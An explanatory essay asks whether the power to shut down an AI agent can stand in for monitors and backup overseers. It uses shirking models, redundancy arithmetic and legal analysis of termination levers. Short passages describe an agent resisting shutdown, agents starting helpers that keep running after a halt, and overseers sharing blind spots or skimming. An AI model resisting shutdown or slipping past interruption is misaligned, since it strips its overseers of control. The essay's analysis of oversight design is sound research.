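# Can the right to shut down an AI agent replace monitoring and backup overseers?

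## The question and the terms it uses

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as browsing the web, running code, sending messages or spending money. It can work for hours with little human involvement. Anyone who uses one has to decide how to keep control of it. For example, a firm might use an AI agent to order stock and pay suppliers. The firm can set up an off switch, which is a dependable way to cut the agent off from its accounts at once. It can also add a monitor, which is a person or another AI system that reads the agent's orders and flags strange ones. A second monitor can read the same orders in case the first misses something. These measures all cost money or slow the work, so the firm would like to know which ones it can do without.

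The argument for relying on the off switch alone is that a firm that can end an AI agent's authority whenever it likes has no need to pay one person to watch the agent, let alone two. In political science, *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting 2003) found that a duplicate agency can be unnecessary to a political principal who can terminate the agency's jurisdiction. Whether anything similar holds for AI agents depends on what ending an agent's authority does. It can do several different things, and each requires different information.

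### Principals, agents and overseers

A principal is a party that gives a task to someone else and can set its terms. The agent is the party that carries it out. In an office, the head of purchasing is a principal and the clerk who places the orders is her agent. In the example above, the firm is the principal and the AI system is the agent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), the standard summary of American agency law, has a narrower definition, which requires both sides to agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies both the legal and the economic idea to AI systems. He notes that a legal agent must be a person, an organisation or a public body, and an AI system is none of these. Agency law therefore applies to AI agents mostly by analogy. The economic idea is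 easier to apply because it requires only that the agent may act against the principal's goals and that the principal cannot see everything the agent does.

An agent's mandate is the authority and access it has for a task. A clerk's mandate might be a company card and the right to sign orders up to a certain sum. An AI agent's mandate consists of its instructions and the credentials for the tools it may use. The instructions and credentials can set different limits. If a firm tells its agent to spend at most $500 but gives it a card with a $20,000 limit, the agent is able to spend up to $20,000.

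Monitoring means gathering information about what an agent does, during or after the act. The head of purchasing monitors the clerk by going through his receipts at the end of the month, and a firm monitors its AI agent by having someone read the log of its actions. Kolt observes that complete monitoring is rarely possible even with people, because the principal often hired the agent for skills she lacks and so cannot judge the work. He expects AI agents to make this worse, since they may act faster and on a larger scale than a human reader can follow. But developers can build software to record its own activity in detail, which clerks don't do.

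An overseer is an agent whose task is to watch another agent, and a backup overseer is another with the same task. For example, two auditors might check the same accounts, or two AI systems might each read every order the purchasing agent places. American law contains many such arrangements, in which a public agency and private litigants can both pursue the same violation. *Redundant Public-Private Enforcement* argues that this overlap may remedy errors, limited budgets, poor information and the enforcers' own failings, but only if the regime is well designed.

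The value of a backup overseer depends on whether overseers choose how hard to work. An auditor who knows that a colleague will recheck the books may skim them, whereas a smoke detector fails at the same rate whether or not there is another one down the hall. Economists call effort endogenous when someone chooses it in response to incentives. An AI monitor's effort would be endogenous if, for example, it read orders more carefully after learning that a poor record would lead to its replacement. If it misses the same share of bad orders regardless of such threats, it is like the smoke detector, and reasoning about auditors does not apply to it.

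### Three things that ending a mandate can do

A termination right is the principal's power to end an agent's mandate. The term covers dismissing an employee and the various ways of stopping an AI system. The principal can use this right to give the agent an incentive, to interrupt it or to replace it.

A termination right is an incentive when the agent behaves well in order to keep the mandate. The agent has to know that a lapse may end the mandate, and has to lose something of value if it does. The principal must also discover lapses often enough for the threat to matter, though she need not discover them quickly. A clerk who expects that padding an invoice in January will lose him his job in March has a reason not to pad it. A termination right could therefore reduce the need for monitoring, since occasional checks with a heavy consequence may deter lapses as well as constant checks would.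 Some monitoring is still necessary, because the threat does not deter an agent whose lapses are never discovered.

Interruption stops harm that is already under way. It works whether or not the agent has a motive, so it can stop a malfunction as well as a theft. But the principal must learn of the harm while some of it can still be prevented, and must know what to cut off. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, whom Kolt quotes, warned in 1960 of machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene". AI agents can also start other agents to help them, so halting the one the principal knows about may leave its helpers running.

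Replacement means removing a bad agent so that a better one can take over. The principal can take her time, and the agent need not care about the outcome. She has to judge how good the current agent is, how good the substitute would be, and what the change would cost. This is already hard with job candidates, who know more about their own abilities than the employer does. With AI systems, the principal must also make sure that the substitute differs from the original. A firm that shuts down its purchasing agent and starts a new copy of the same model, with the same instructions and tools, has not replaced it in this sense, because a fault in one copy is probably in all of them. For the same reason, a failure in one copy is evidence about the others.

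Suppose the purchasing agent starts paying a fraudulent supplier on Monday morning and an accountant discovers it on Friday. Used for interruption, the off switch is too late to stop the payments that cleared during the week, though it can still prevent Saturday's. Used for replacement, it is early enough on Friday, provided the firm can tell whether another model would have recognised the fraud. As an incentive, the threat of shutdown had to deter the agent on Monday, which it could have done only if the agent knew it was doing wrong and had some stake in keeping the job.

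Kolt lists termination among the ways to enforce an agent's duties, alongside legal penalties and informal sanctions such as a damaged reputation. The prospect of any of these punishments gives an agent a reason to behave. But he cautions that ending an AI agent's mandate may be too disruptive where the agent runs something important, and that a capable agent might resist. He adds that AI agents do not by default value money or personal freedom, so it is unclear how fines or prison could deter them. His argument is about penalties, but it applies equally to termination as an incentive, which works only if the agent values keeping its mandate.

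Kolt thinks that building in such a stake could backfire, since an agent that values its own freedom has a reason to resist being shut down. This seems to be the most important difficulty in applying the theory to AI agents. The threat of shutdown works best on an agent that wants to continue, but such an agent is harder to interrupt than one that does not mind stopping. A developer who strengthens either the threat or the ability to interrupt may therefore weaken the other. Whether current AI systems already have something like a wish to continue is an empirical question, and Kolt cites research that points to power-seeking tendencies in some of them.

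He also argues that harm from AI agents often comes from incompetence, whereas harm from human agents often comes from disloyalty. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts an experiment by the AI company Anthropic that fits this description fairly well. Anthropic told its model Claude to run a small office vending machine at a profit, choosing the stock and setting the prices. Claude found suppliers for the drinks people wanted, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and failed to notice that people were exploiting its prices. By the end of the month the business had lost money. A threat to take the shop away would probably not have helped, because Claude could not tell that people were taking advantage of it.

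Months later Anthropic tried again with improved models and better oversight tools, including a second AI agent acting as "CEO". Results in its own offices improved substantially, but because the models and the oversight changed together, nobody can tell how much the overseer contributed. A vending machine that Claude ran at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal* still lost more than $1,000, and Claude gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

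### The levers and who holds them

An employer can dismiss a clerk in a single act, but control over an AI system is divided among several parties. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use, such as the firm that bought it. The developer is the company that trained the underlying model. A cloud provider often owns the machines the model runs on, and the state can give orders to all three.

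| Lever | What it ends | Who can usually pull it | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting a run | The task in progress | The deployer; also the developer or cloud provider, if the run uses its machines | Other runs of the same model, and helpers the agent has started elsewhere |
| Revoking credentials | The agent's access to accounts, tools and services | The deployer, and whoever issued the credentials | The run itself, and any action that needs no login |
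| Withdrawing a model | Use of a released model, because of its risks or on an official order | The developer; a cloud provider for the copies it hosts; the state, by ordering either to act | Copies that others have downloaded |
| Retiring a model | The model's availability, usually on a date announced in advance | The developer or cloud provider | Everything, until that date |

Halting a run and revoking credentials are the forms of shutdown best suited to interruption. Withdrawal can also stop harm, but it cuts off all users at once, which is much more disruptive for those whose agents were behaving properly. Retirement, also called deprecation, follows a schedule, so it is of little use in an emergency and belongs with replacement.

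The party with the power to act often lacks the information it needs. The purchasing firm can see the fraudulent invoices but cannot withdraw the model from other users, and the developer that can withdraw it cannot see the firm's ledger. Gardhouse and colleagues find this kind of gap in the European Union's AI Act, which divides duties among model providers, system providers and deployers. They argue that AI agents widen the differences in what each of these parties knows.

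In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) reject governing AI agents through incentives and penalties as if they were people. They point out that an AI agent affects the outside world by calling other software, which can demand authentication, enforce a spending limit or refuse the request. In one example, a historian asks an agent to buy any book on an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a copy that two pricing algorithms have bid up to $24 million and tries to buy it, but the card company declines the payment.

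The card company acted as an overseer when it checked the transaction against the historian's credit limit, even though nobody had to notice anything or shut the agent down. The historian neither appointed this overseer nor pays it directly. Its protection also covers only the actions it checks. Desai and Riedl themselves describe OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer and can execute any command the user could type, including commands that delete files. No bank or similar third party checks those commands.

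The law has long dealt with revoking an agent's authority. Under the American Law Institute's rules, a principal may revoke it at almost any time, even if the two have agreed otherwise, and the revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it. But the agent keeps its apparent authority for as long as outsiders can reasonably believe that it still acts for the principal. Similarly, a firm may tell its AI purchasing agent to stop while the agent's payment credentials remain valid and suppliers go on accepting its orders. To end the agent's authority fully, the firm has to deal with the outsiders as well as the agent.

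*The Law of Stop* (2026) compares official instruments by who may order a halt and what the order stops. The risk framework of the American standards body NIST calls for mechanisms to disengage or deactivate a misbehaving system, but leaves them to the organisations involved and gives no outside authority the power to use them. Another instrument requires developers, providers and users to activate an emergency shutdown on request unless they have good cause to refuse. In some cases, nobody may be able to shut an agent down. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, whom Kolt quotes, fears that agents with no known owner, or no settled authority to turn them off, could end up like abandoned satellites.

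### Two claims that are easy to confuse

"The power to terminate replaces oversight" can mean that the power to dismiss an overseer replaces a second overseer. In an office, this would mean that a firm that can fire its auditor needs only one. It can also mean that the power to shut down the AI agent replaces all overseers, which would mean that a firm that can fire its purchasing clerk needs no auditor.

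Ting's result bears on the claim about dismissing overseers because it concerns duplicates, meaning agents with the same task. When that task is to watch someone, the duplicate is a backup overseer. Under the claim, the firm still has an auditor, and the threat of dismissal is meant to make the auditor look carefully. The claim leaves open how the firm would find out that the auditor had not looked and, if the auditor is an AI system, whether it has anything to lose.

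The claim about shutting down the AI agent is much stronger, because replacing the monitors removes the party that was supposed to tell the firm when to use the switch. Kolt remarks that monitoring identifies problems without penalising or preventing them, which is a fair reason to have an off switch. But he also holds that a principal without a detailed record of misconduct cannot take remedial action, which is as good a reason not to rely on the switch alone. The strong claim can still be true where harm is immediately visible, small and easy to undo. A vending machine that loses a few hundred dollars comes close, since the owner can see the loss in the till and unplug the machine. If an agent has access to a company's payments or files, however, the damage may be complete before anyone who could stop it has heard of it.

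## How the threat of dismissal produces effort

The threat of dismissal produces effort only if the agent has something to lose and the principal discovers lapses often enough. The example of an auditor who can either read a firm's invoices properly or skim them illustrates how much of each is needed. Careful reading is tedious, and the firm cannot see how carefully he reads.

The standard treatment, Shapiro and Stiglitz's *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (1984), offers an explanation for why wages do not fall until everyone has a job. It starts from the assumption that employers cannot watch their workers all the time. The simpler version below runs month by month and at first ignores any other job the auditor might find.

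### The effort condition

Each month the firm pays the auditor b dollars, and he would pay c dollars to avoid the effort of working carefully. He values a dollar next month at d dollars today, where d is less than 1. If he skims, there is a probability q that the firm finds out and dismisses him, after which he gets nothing. As long as he works carefully, he keeps the job.

A careful auditor gains b − c every month. The value of the whole stream, which is his continuation value, is

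V = (b − c) + d(b − c) + d²(b − c) + … = (b − c)/(1 − d).

Now suppose he thinks about skimming for one month and then going back to careful work. He saves c today. With probability q he loses a job that would have been worth V next month, or dV today. He therefore works carefully if

d · q · V ≥ c.

Checking a single month is enough because he faces the same situation every month, so if he doesn't gain from skimming once, he doesn't gain from skimming for a year.

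Let b = 3, c = 1 and d = 0.9, with money in thousands of dollars. Then V = 2/0.1 = 20, and losing the job next month costs him 18 in today's money. Skimming saves him 1, so he works carefully if q is at least 1/18, or about 5.6%. If rechecking a month's work always reveals skimming, the firm can recheck one month in eighteen, chosen at random, and he will read carefully every month.

This is a large saving, but the condition fails if either monitoring or pay is too low. If q = 0, the left-hand side is zero however much the firm pays. If b = 1.1, the job is worth only 1 to him, so even if the firm caught every lapse, he would lose only 0.9 by skimming and save 1.

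| Change to the example | Value of the job, V | Lowest q that produces careful work |
|---|---|---|
| None (b = 3, c = 1, d = 0.9) | 20 | 5.6% |
| Pay rises to 5 | 40 | 2.8% |
| Pay falls to 2 | 10 | 11.1% |
| Pay falls to 1.1 | 1 | None |
| The auditor cares less about the future (d = 0.5) | 4 | 50% |
| A dismissed auditor finds another job worth 15 | 20, of which he can lose 5 | 22.2% |
| The firm wrongly dismisses a careful auditor 2% of the time | 16.9 | 8.6% |

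False alarms weaken the incentive to work carefully in two ways. If the firm wrongly dismisses a careful auditor with probability f each month, the job is worth less to him, because V falls to (b − c)/(1 − d(1 − f)). Careful work also protects him less, since he may lose the job anyway. If q is the total chance of dismissal in a month when he skims, the condition becomes d(q − f)V ≥ c. With f = 2%, the required q rises from 5.6% to about 8.6%. The incentive depends on the gap between q and f, so a firm that fires people often but almost at random gets little effort.

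The condition also shows how much the threat of dismissal can reduce monitoring. With c and d fixed, the required detection probability is inversely proportional to the surplus b − c. Doubling the surplus halves the monitoring required, but no finite surplus reduces it to zero.

With a 5.6% chance of being caught each month, an auditor who always skims despite the threat, perhaps because he does not realise that he is missing anything, will last eighteen months on average before the firm finds out. A rate of checking that is high enough to deter skimming can therefore be far too low to stop harm in progress.

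Shapiro and Stiglitz write the condition in terms of the wage an employer must pay:

w ≥ rU + (r + s + q)e/q.

Here w is the wage, e the cost of effort, r the interest rate, U the value of being unemployed, q the rate at which the employer catches shirkers, and s the rate at which workers leave for unrelated reasons. The required wage rises when detection gets worse, when workers are less patient or expect to leave soon anyway, and when unemployment is more comfortable or shorter. If dismissed workers could immediately get equally good jobs, they would lose nothing by being dismissed, and everybody would shirk. Shapiro and Stiglitz conclude that some unemployment must persist for the threat to work.

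In the model, employers also choose how much to monitor, so a firm can pay for stricter supervision or for higher wages. A firm should pay higher wages if supervision is expensive or if it loses a lot when a worker shirks. The paper gives capital-intensive firms as a possible example, since they do pay more to apparently similar workers. The off switch is supposed to offer the same trade, with the threat of dismissal replacing supervision, but in the model that replacement is a matter of degree.

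### Paying for something to lose

The surplus that makes the job worth keeping is called a rent, and somebody has to pay it. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, studied this problem for overseers who might take bribes, such as police officers and auditors. Olken's *Corruption Lecture* sets up the model with an enforcer who earns a wage w and could earn v elsewhere. If he takes a bribe, his employer detects it with probability p, and he then earns only v. If the bribe goes undetected, he keeps both it and the wage.

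In a single period, the employee stays honest if p(w − v) is at least (1 − p) times the bribe, where p is the chance of detection, w is his wage and v is what he could earn elsewhere. If the bribe is $1,000 and the chance of detection is 50%, he must earn $1,000 more than he could elsewhere. At 10% the premium has to be $9,000, and at 1% it has to be $99,000. The required premium rises as detection becomes less likely, and it rises most steeply when the chance of detection is already low.

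Becker and Stigler thought the employer could recover this money by charging an entrance fee. Recruits should be willing to pay for a job that pays $9,000 above the market. A related device is the performance bond, a deposit that the worker forfeits if the employer catches him. For example, Rasmusen (2005) mentions in *Further Topics in Moral Hazard* that contractors on San Francisco's BART subway had to post bonds for 100% of their contracts. Surety companies will generally bond a contractor for five to twenty times his net worth and charge 0.6% of the bond per year.

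Shapiro and Stiglitz give two reasons why ordinary workers seldom post bonds that they would forfeit for shirking. Many workers do not have the money. More seriously, the employer has a reason to accuse honest workers of shirking so that it can keep their deposits, and outsiders usually cannot tell who is right. Pay that rises with seniority creates the same problem, because workers accept less than they are worth when young and expect to make up the difference later, which tempts the employer to dismiss them just before the higher pay begins. Concern for their reputation restrains employers to some extent, but job applicants often cannot tell which past dismissals were fair.

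Akerlof and Katz find that, without an explicit bond, paying a wage premium is cheaper in a variety of stylised cases than accepting that workers will shirk early in their careers.

Voters have even fewer tools, since they cannot set a politician's bonus or hold his deposit and can only remove him. *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Ferejohn, 1986) therefore treats an election as a decision about whether to dismiss the incumbent. Voters in this model look back at what he achieved and keep him if it meets a standard, whereas in earlier theories they compared the promises of rival candidates. If the standard is too low, the incumbent does only enough to meet it, and if it is out of reach, he may as well give up and enjoy the rest of his term.

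Ferejohn concluded that voters should hold every term to the same standard. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in a comment also titled *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, found an error in his argument for this. Voters do better with standards that get more lenient the longer a politician has served. More lenient standards in later terms make the office more valuable, so the politician will do more early on to keep it. The correction doesn't change the basic logic, but it goes against the intuition that a principal should apply the threat evenly.

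### What to look for and what to tell the agent

So far q has been a given number, but in practice the principal chooses what to look for. A medical board, for example, could watch for one serious sign of malpractice and revoke a doctor's licence when it appears. Or it could collect many weak signs and suspend the doctor once there are enough of them.

*Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong, 2022) studies a principal who can freely choose how to monitor an agent. If she wants effort for as long as she employs him, she should look for rare but informative bad news that arrives at random, dismiss him as soon as it arrives, and ignore any weaker signal. Over time the bad news should become rarer and more precise. The agent's continuation value grows the longer he stays, which makes dismissal a stronger threat, so the principal can use it less often. The rate of dismissals falls so fast that some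 agents keep their jobs forever.

In Wong's model, the principal ignores weak signs, though they seem useful, because the agent sees the same signals she does. If his prospects changed with every small sign, he would always know where he stood and could adjust his effort to suit, for instance by easing off after a good run. By reacting only to strong evidence, the principal gives him fewer chances to do this.

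The result assumes that the principal commits in advance to both the monitoring and the dismissals, that the wage is fixed, and that effort is all or nothing. Wong also assumes that the cost of a test is the average cost of the results it can give, and that testing the same effort twice is never cheaper than getting the same information from a single test. Perfectly conclusive evidence is infinitely expensive, so the bad news can be wrong and a careful agent may lose his job. If the principal tolerates some shirking, the best scheme can also use good news, which earns the agent permanent tenure and leaves him free to stop working.

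The commitment assumption is strong, because a principal may not want to follow the plan once the agent has done his work. It also matters that the principal and the agent see the same signals. *Contracting with Repeated Moral Hazard and Private Evaluations* (Fuchs 2005) studies the opposite case, in which only the principal sees the output. For example, an analyst and his boss can both count the pages of the analyst's report, but only the boss knows whether it is any good.

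To motivate the analyst, the boss must punish him for bad reports. But if she saves money whenever she calls a report bad, she will call good reports bad. So the punishment has to hurt the analyst without benefiting her, which means it has to destroy something of value. Dismissal can do this, since it ends a relationship that was worth something to both of them. It is therefore a more believable punishment than a forfeited bond, unless the boss can replace the analyst at no cost.

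Fuchs shows that the principal loses nothing by using a simple contract in which she pays a constant wage above the market rate and gives no feedback until the day she fires the agent. She considers his whole record when deciding whether to fire him. With a fixed end date, the best contract destroys value only at the end, and only if every outcome was bad. In an open-ended relationship, reviews at long fixed intervals come close to the ideal outcome when both sides are very patient. This supports being patient in judging an agent, provided nothing terrible can happen between reviews.

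Adding a second agent can also keep the principal honest. If two analysts compete for a prize, their boss has to pay it to one of them whatever she reports, so she has no reason to lie about who did better. The second analyst is not a backup overseer, because he does not check the first one's work.

### Whether the principal will carry out the threat

Suppose the firm announces that it will recheck 5.6% of the auditor's months, and the auditor believes it and works carefully. The firm then knows that a recheck would find nothing, and because rechecks cost money, it would rather skip them. The auditor can work this out too, and then he has no reason to be careful.

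*On the Role of Commitment in a Class of Signaling Problems* (Jost, 1994) shows how a principal's contract depends on whether she can commit to a monitoring policy. If she can, she checks some of the time and pays a complying agent more when she has checked him. If she cannot, she will check only if checking costs her no more than not checking. Her contract therefore has to pay the agent more when she does not check, by exactly the cost of a check, so that she saves nothing by skipping it.

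When checking becomes more expensive, a principal who can commit to a checking rate checks less often, but one who cannot commit has to check more often. The extra pay for unchecked work has gone up, so she lowers the pay for work that passes a check to keep the total affordable. Passing is then worth less, so each check deters less and she needs more of them. The simple effort condition is therefore somewhat optimistic, because it assumes the announced q is the real one. A firm can avoid this problem by automating the checks or hiring an outsider to carry them out on a fixed schedule.

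Termination has its own credibility problem because the principal may use it for reasons unrelated to the agent's conduct. *Flexibility Versus Security in Agency Contracts with Moral Hazard* (Bozzoli and Pommey, 2026) studies a principal who discovers a better opportunity after the agent has done his work but before the project is finished. Only she knows how good the opportunity is. If she cancels the project, the agent never gets his bonus for success, and he takes this into account when he decides how hard to work.

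Suppose effort costs the agent 1 and raises the chance of success from 40% to 80%. If the principal is certain to finish the project, a success bonus of 2.5 is enough, because a 40-point increase in the chance of earning it is worth 1. If she will finish only half the time, the bonus has to be 5. But a bigger bonus makes finishing less attractive to her, so she is more likely to cancel, and the agent trusts her even less. She can prevent this by promising a fee if she cancels, which makes canceling more expensive for her.

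Bozzoli and Pommey find that, depending on the circumstances, the principal may choose to give up the right to leave, agree to pay a fee if she leaves, or keep the right to leave for free. Free exit can be the best choice for her, but it always leads her to cancel too many worthwhile projects from society's point of view, and they argue that banning contracts that allow it can be justified. This finding depends on the agent being paid on completion and working less when he expects cancellation, so it would not apply to an agent that works equally hard either way.

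In the auditor example, too, an unrestricted right to terminate can roughly double the monitoring the firm needs. If each month there is a 10% chance that the firm will end the auditor's contract for its own reasons, however carefully he works, his job is worth about 10.5 instead of 20. The required detection probability then rises from 5.6% to 11.7%.

The extreme case is an agent who expects to lose his job whatever he does. In *Fire At Will*, Alexander and Holloway (2026) model American civil servants under two sets of rules. Under at-will employment, a new administration can fire anyone for any reason. Under just-cause rules, it needs hard evidence of shirking, which it can get only by paying to monitor. They assume that the administration prefers officials from its own party strongly enough to replace every official from the other party if it can.

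At-will rules work well on officials from the administration's own party. These officials keep their jobs if their projects succeed, so they have a reason to work even though the administration never monitors them. This is the closest example in this literature of a right of termination replacing monitoring. It is possible because everyone can see whether a project succeeded without having to monitor the official. With the values Alexander and Holloway use in their diagrams, a project fails 12.5% of the time if the official works and 62.5% of the time if he does not. This difference, q − f in the effort condition, is large at 50 percentage points.

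Officials from the other party do no work under at-will rules, because they face dismissal whether their projects succeed or fail. Just-cause rules can get some effort out of them, because honest work then fully protects them from dismissal. The administration wants evidence against them, so it monitors some of the time, and they work some of the time. They cannot work all of the time, because the administration would then stop monitoring, as in Jost's model.

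Alexander and Holloway conclude that job protection becomes more valuable as the share of officials from the other party grows. The officials in their model care only about keeping their jobs, not about professional pride or public service, so the model probably exaggerates how little threatened officials would do. The point about incentives is still sound. A principal who can dismiss an agent for any reason has to convince the agent that she will mostly do so for poor work.

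### Discretion and deadlines

A principal can avoid some of these problems by fixing in advance when the mandate ends. The effect on the agent's effort depends on whether good work can change what happens then.

If the auditor's contract ends on a known date and the firm will not renew it, he has nothing to lose in the last month, so he skims. In the month before, he risks only one more month's pay, which is too little to deter him if he probably won't get caught. With b = 3, c = 1, d = 0.9 and a 10% chance of detection, nearly double what an open-ended job requires, working backwards from the end shows that he skims for the last six months. A pension he forfeits for misconduct would help, as would a real chance of renewal.

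Deadlines have the opposite effect when the agent can escape them by succeeding. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *A Tenure-Clock Problem*, consider a worker who knows whether he is good enough for a project and an employer who does not. A good worker may have a breakthrough at any time, and more effort makes it more likely, while a mediocre one never will. A good worker with years ahead of him has little reason to hurry, so he starts slowly and works harder as the deadline approaches. Universities and law firms often set such deadlines, evaluating candidates by a fixed date and granting tenure or partnership to those who pass.

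The employer could instead decide as she goes when to stop the project. But when the worker is not trying, his failures are weak evidence about his ability, so she hesitates to dismiss him. He notices her hesitation and tries even less. A firm deadline breaks this cycle. Chen and Ishida find that a deadline is worthwhile when both sides are strongly tempted to put things off, but not always otherwise.

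An employer with discretion over when to stop can also stop too early. If a worker who is coasting almost never succeeds, she learns almost nothing from his failures and may give up early to save on wages. Committing to a later date then gives the project a better chance. Both kinds of deadline require less of the employer than a threat to punish individual lapses, because she does not have to catch the worker idling. She does still have to recognise a success and tolerate the slow start.

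### Evidence from teachers and venture capitalists

There is some evidence that people respond to easier dismissal. *The Effect of Employment Protection on Teacher Effort* (Jacob, 2013) studied a 2004 agreement between Chicago's public schools and the teachers' union. It let principals dismiss probationary teachers for any reason, without the usual documentation and hearings, while tenured teachers kept their protection. Jacob compared how absences changed in the two groups after the agreement, so that anything affecting all teachers alike would cancel out. He estimated that the policy reduced annual absences among probationary teachers by roughly 10%, and the share who missed 15 days or more by a larger proportion.

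This supports the basic mechanism, and the effect is moderate. But schools record absences anyway, so the chance of detection was close to 100% even before the new rules. The rules changed what could happen to a teacher known to be absent. Their effect provides less evidence about parts of the job that are hard to see, such as how well a teacher prepares a lesson, where the effort condition predicts a weaker response.

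Venture capital offers more direct evidence on whether the power to terminate can substitute for monitoring. Venture capitalists usually fund a young company in rounds and can refuse the next one, which may put it out of business. They can also monitor the company by visiting and talking to its managers, but this is harder when it is far away. If the two methods are substitutes, distant investors should rely more on funding in rounds.

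*The Causes and Consequences of Venture Capital Stage Financing* (Tian, 2011) found that venture capital investors who were farther from a company used more financing rounds, left less time between them and put less money into each. Companies funded in more rounds were also more likely to go public, performed better in the year they did so and survived longer afterwards, but only when the investor was far away. One would expect this if nearby investors were already getting the same benefit from their visits.

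This comparison is weaker than the one in Chicago because distance was not randomly assigned, and investors may choose different kinds of companies when they invest far from home. It does fit the theory's prediction that a principal who finds monitoring expensive will rely more on termination. But the distant investors still monitored their companies. Before each round, an investor has to find out how the company is doing to decide whether it deserves more money. By funding companies in more frequent rounds, the distant investors replaced some of their visits with these reviews, which took place while they could still withhold the money.

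## What a backup overseer adds

The threat of dismissal may make an auditor read every invoice, but it will not help him recognize a forged invoice that looks exactly like a real one. A firm can add a backup overseer to catch what a careful auditor misses. How much the backup adds depends on whether it misses different things than the auditor does, and on whether both still look carefully once each knows about the other.

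### The arithmetic of independent checks

Suppose an overseer misses 20% of the bad orders that a purchasing agent places, and the firm adds a backup that also misses 20%, independently of the first. The backup misses 20% of the bad orders that the first overseer missed, so 4% get past both. A third such overseer reduces this to 0.8%. In general, n independent overseers that each miss a share p of bad orders let through a share pⁿ. Each additional overseer adds the same cost and, in this example, catches 80% of the bad orders that the others missed.

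Engineers use this arithmetic to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. The political scientist Martin Landau applied it to government in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He argued that a government without overlap has no protection when one of its parts fails, whereas reformers tended to treat overlapping agencies as waste. He counted the American separation of powers as useful duplication. The argument works only if the duplicates fail independently.

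Jonathan Bendor applied the idea to public transport in *Redundancy in Public Transit* (1980), which contrasted the conventional view that duplication is wasteful with the view of a small group of political scientists and economists that it could make public programmes more reliable. His book *Parallel Systems* (1985) developed the case. Where rival groups planned a transit system, competition made it harder for anyone to fix the conclusion in advance and led to a final design that nobody had started with, though it also made the disputes personal. This is decent evidence that rivals can improve a plan, but it may not apply to backup overseers who, like two auditors reading the same invoices, might never discuss their work with each other.

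The Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 was a more direct test of the reliability argument. It closed the Bay Bridge between San Francisco and Oakland, but drivers could use other bridges and commuters could take the train through a tube under the bay. Access Magazine's *Redundancy* notes that the tube had a great deal of unused capacity. The duplication helped because the earthquake had left the tube usable.

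Duplication does not always provide a backup. *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy* (Blanken and Lepore, 2012) classifies military duplication by whether the units are alike and whether the commander uses everything they produce or only the best of it. Two auditors who split the invoices get through twice as many, but only one of them reads each invoice. They back each other up only if both read the same invoices and the firm needs just one of them to notice the fraud.

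### Missing bad orders and stopping good ones

An overseer can also stop a good order. Larry Heimann's *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993) applied this point to NASA, which can launch an unsafe shuttle or delay a safe one. If several units review a launch in series, any of them can block it, so NASA launches fewer unsafe shuttles and delays more safe ones. If they review it in parallel and any one unit's approval is enough, the opposite happens.

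The same choice arises with the purchasing agent. Suppose each overseer misses 20% of bad orders and wrongly stops 5% of good ones, and all these errors are independent.

| Overseers and rule | Bad orders that get through | Good orders stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 5% |
| Two, either can stop an order | 4% | 9.8% |
| Two, both must agree to stop it | 36% | 0.25% |
| Three, any one can stop an order | 0.8% | 14.3% |
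| Three, two must agree | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| Three, all must agree | 48.8% | 0.01% |

Reaching the 0.8% in the simple calculation therefore means stopping more good orders. If one order in a thousand is bad, a single overseer stops about 50 good orders for every thousand the agent places, and three overseers who can each stop an order stop about 142. Someone has to look into all of them, and after a few weeks of false alarms that person may start approving them without checking.

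A majority vote among three overseers lets through fewer bad orders than a single overseer does, and wrongly stops fewer good ones. Letting any one of the three stop an order is better than a majority vote only if letting a bad order through does at least 1,400 times as much harm as wrongly stopping a good one. That may be true of an agent that can empty the company's bank account, but it is unlikely for one that orders printer paper. The choice also depends on what a stop involves. Holding one order for an hour does little harm, but shutting down the whole agent every time an overseer objects would make it nearly useless.

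### When overseers share a blind spot

Two computers on the same power supply will both shut down when it fails. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it limits what backups can achieve, however many there are.

*Three Ceilings*, a theoretical paper on markets for expert advice, splits an error rate into a common part and an individual part. *Three Ceilings* (2026) writes the total as

π = π_c + (1 − π_c)π_i,

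where π_c is the chance of an error that everyone makes together and π_i is the chance that one of them errs alone when there is no common error. Suppose each overseer still misses 20% of bad orders, but half of its misses have a cause that affects all the overseers, such as a style of forgery that none of them knows. Then π_c is 10%, and π_i has to be 11.1% to make up the total. Three overseers all miss

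0.10 + 0.90 × 0.111³ = 10.1%

of bad orders, which is more than twelve times the 0.8% that independence would give. Two overseers miss 11.1%, and no number of them can get below 10%.

Most of the possible benefit therefore comes from the first backup. After that, the firm should work on the cause of the misses that the overseers share. If it reduces these from half of each overseer's misses to a quarter, two overseers will miss 7.4%, which is less than a hundred overseers would miss with the original blind spot.

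### Leaving the looking to someone else

So far we have assumed that each overseer misses a fixed share of orders, no matter who else is watching. If overseers can choose how hard to work, adding a backup can also change how much effort everyone makes. Andreas Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) analyses a situation in which a group needs only one person to act, but acting is a burden and everyone would rather someone else did it.

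Suppose each of n overseers can look at an order but loses k by looking. If anyone catches a bad order, every overseer gains v, perhaps because they all keep their jobs. Assume for now that anyone who looks at a bad order will detect the problem. A single overseer will look as long as v is greater than k. With several overseers, each wants to look only if nobody else will. Unless they agree on who should look, the natural outcome is that each looks some of the time, just often enough that the others are indifferent between looking and not looking.

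Let s be the chance that any one overseer does not look. An overseer who looks gets v − k for certain. One who does not look gets v unless all the others also fail to look, which is worth v(1 − sⁿ⁻¹) on average. These are equal when

sⁿ⁻¹ = k/v.

The chance that nobody looks is sⁿ, which is therefore

(k/v)^(n/(n−1)).

If the effort of looking is a fifth of the value of catching a problem (k/v = 0.2), the chance that nobody looks is zero with one overseer, 4% with two, and 13.4% with five.

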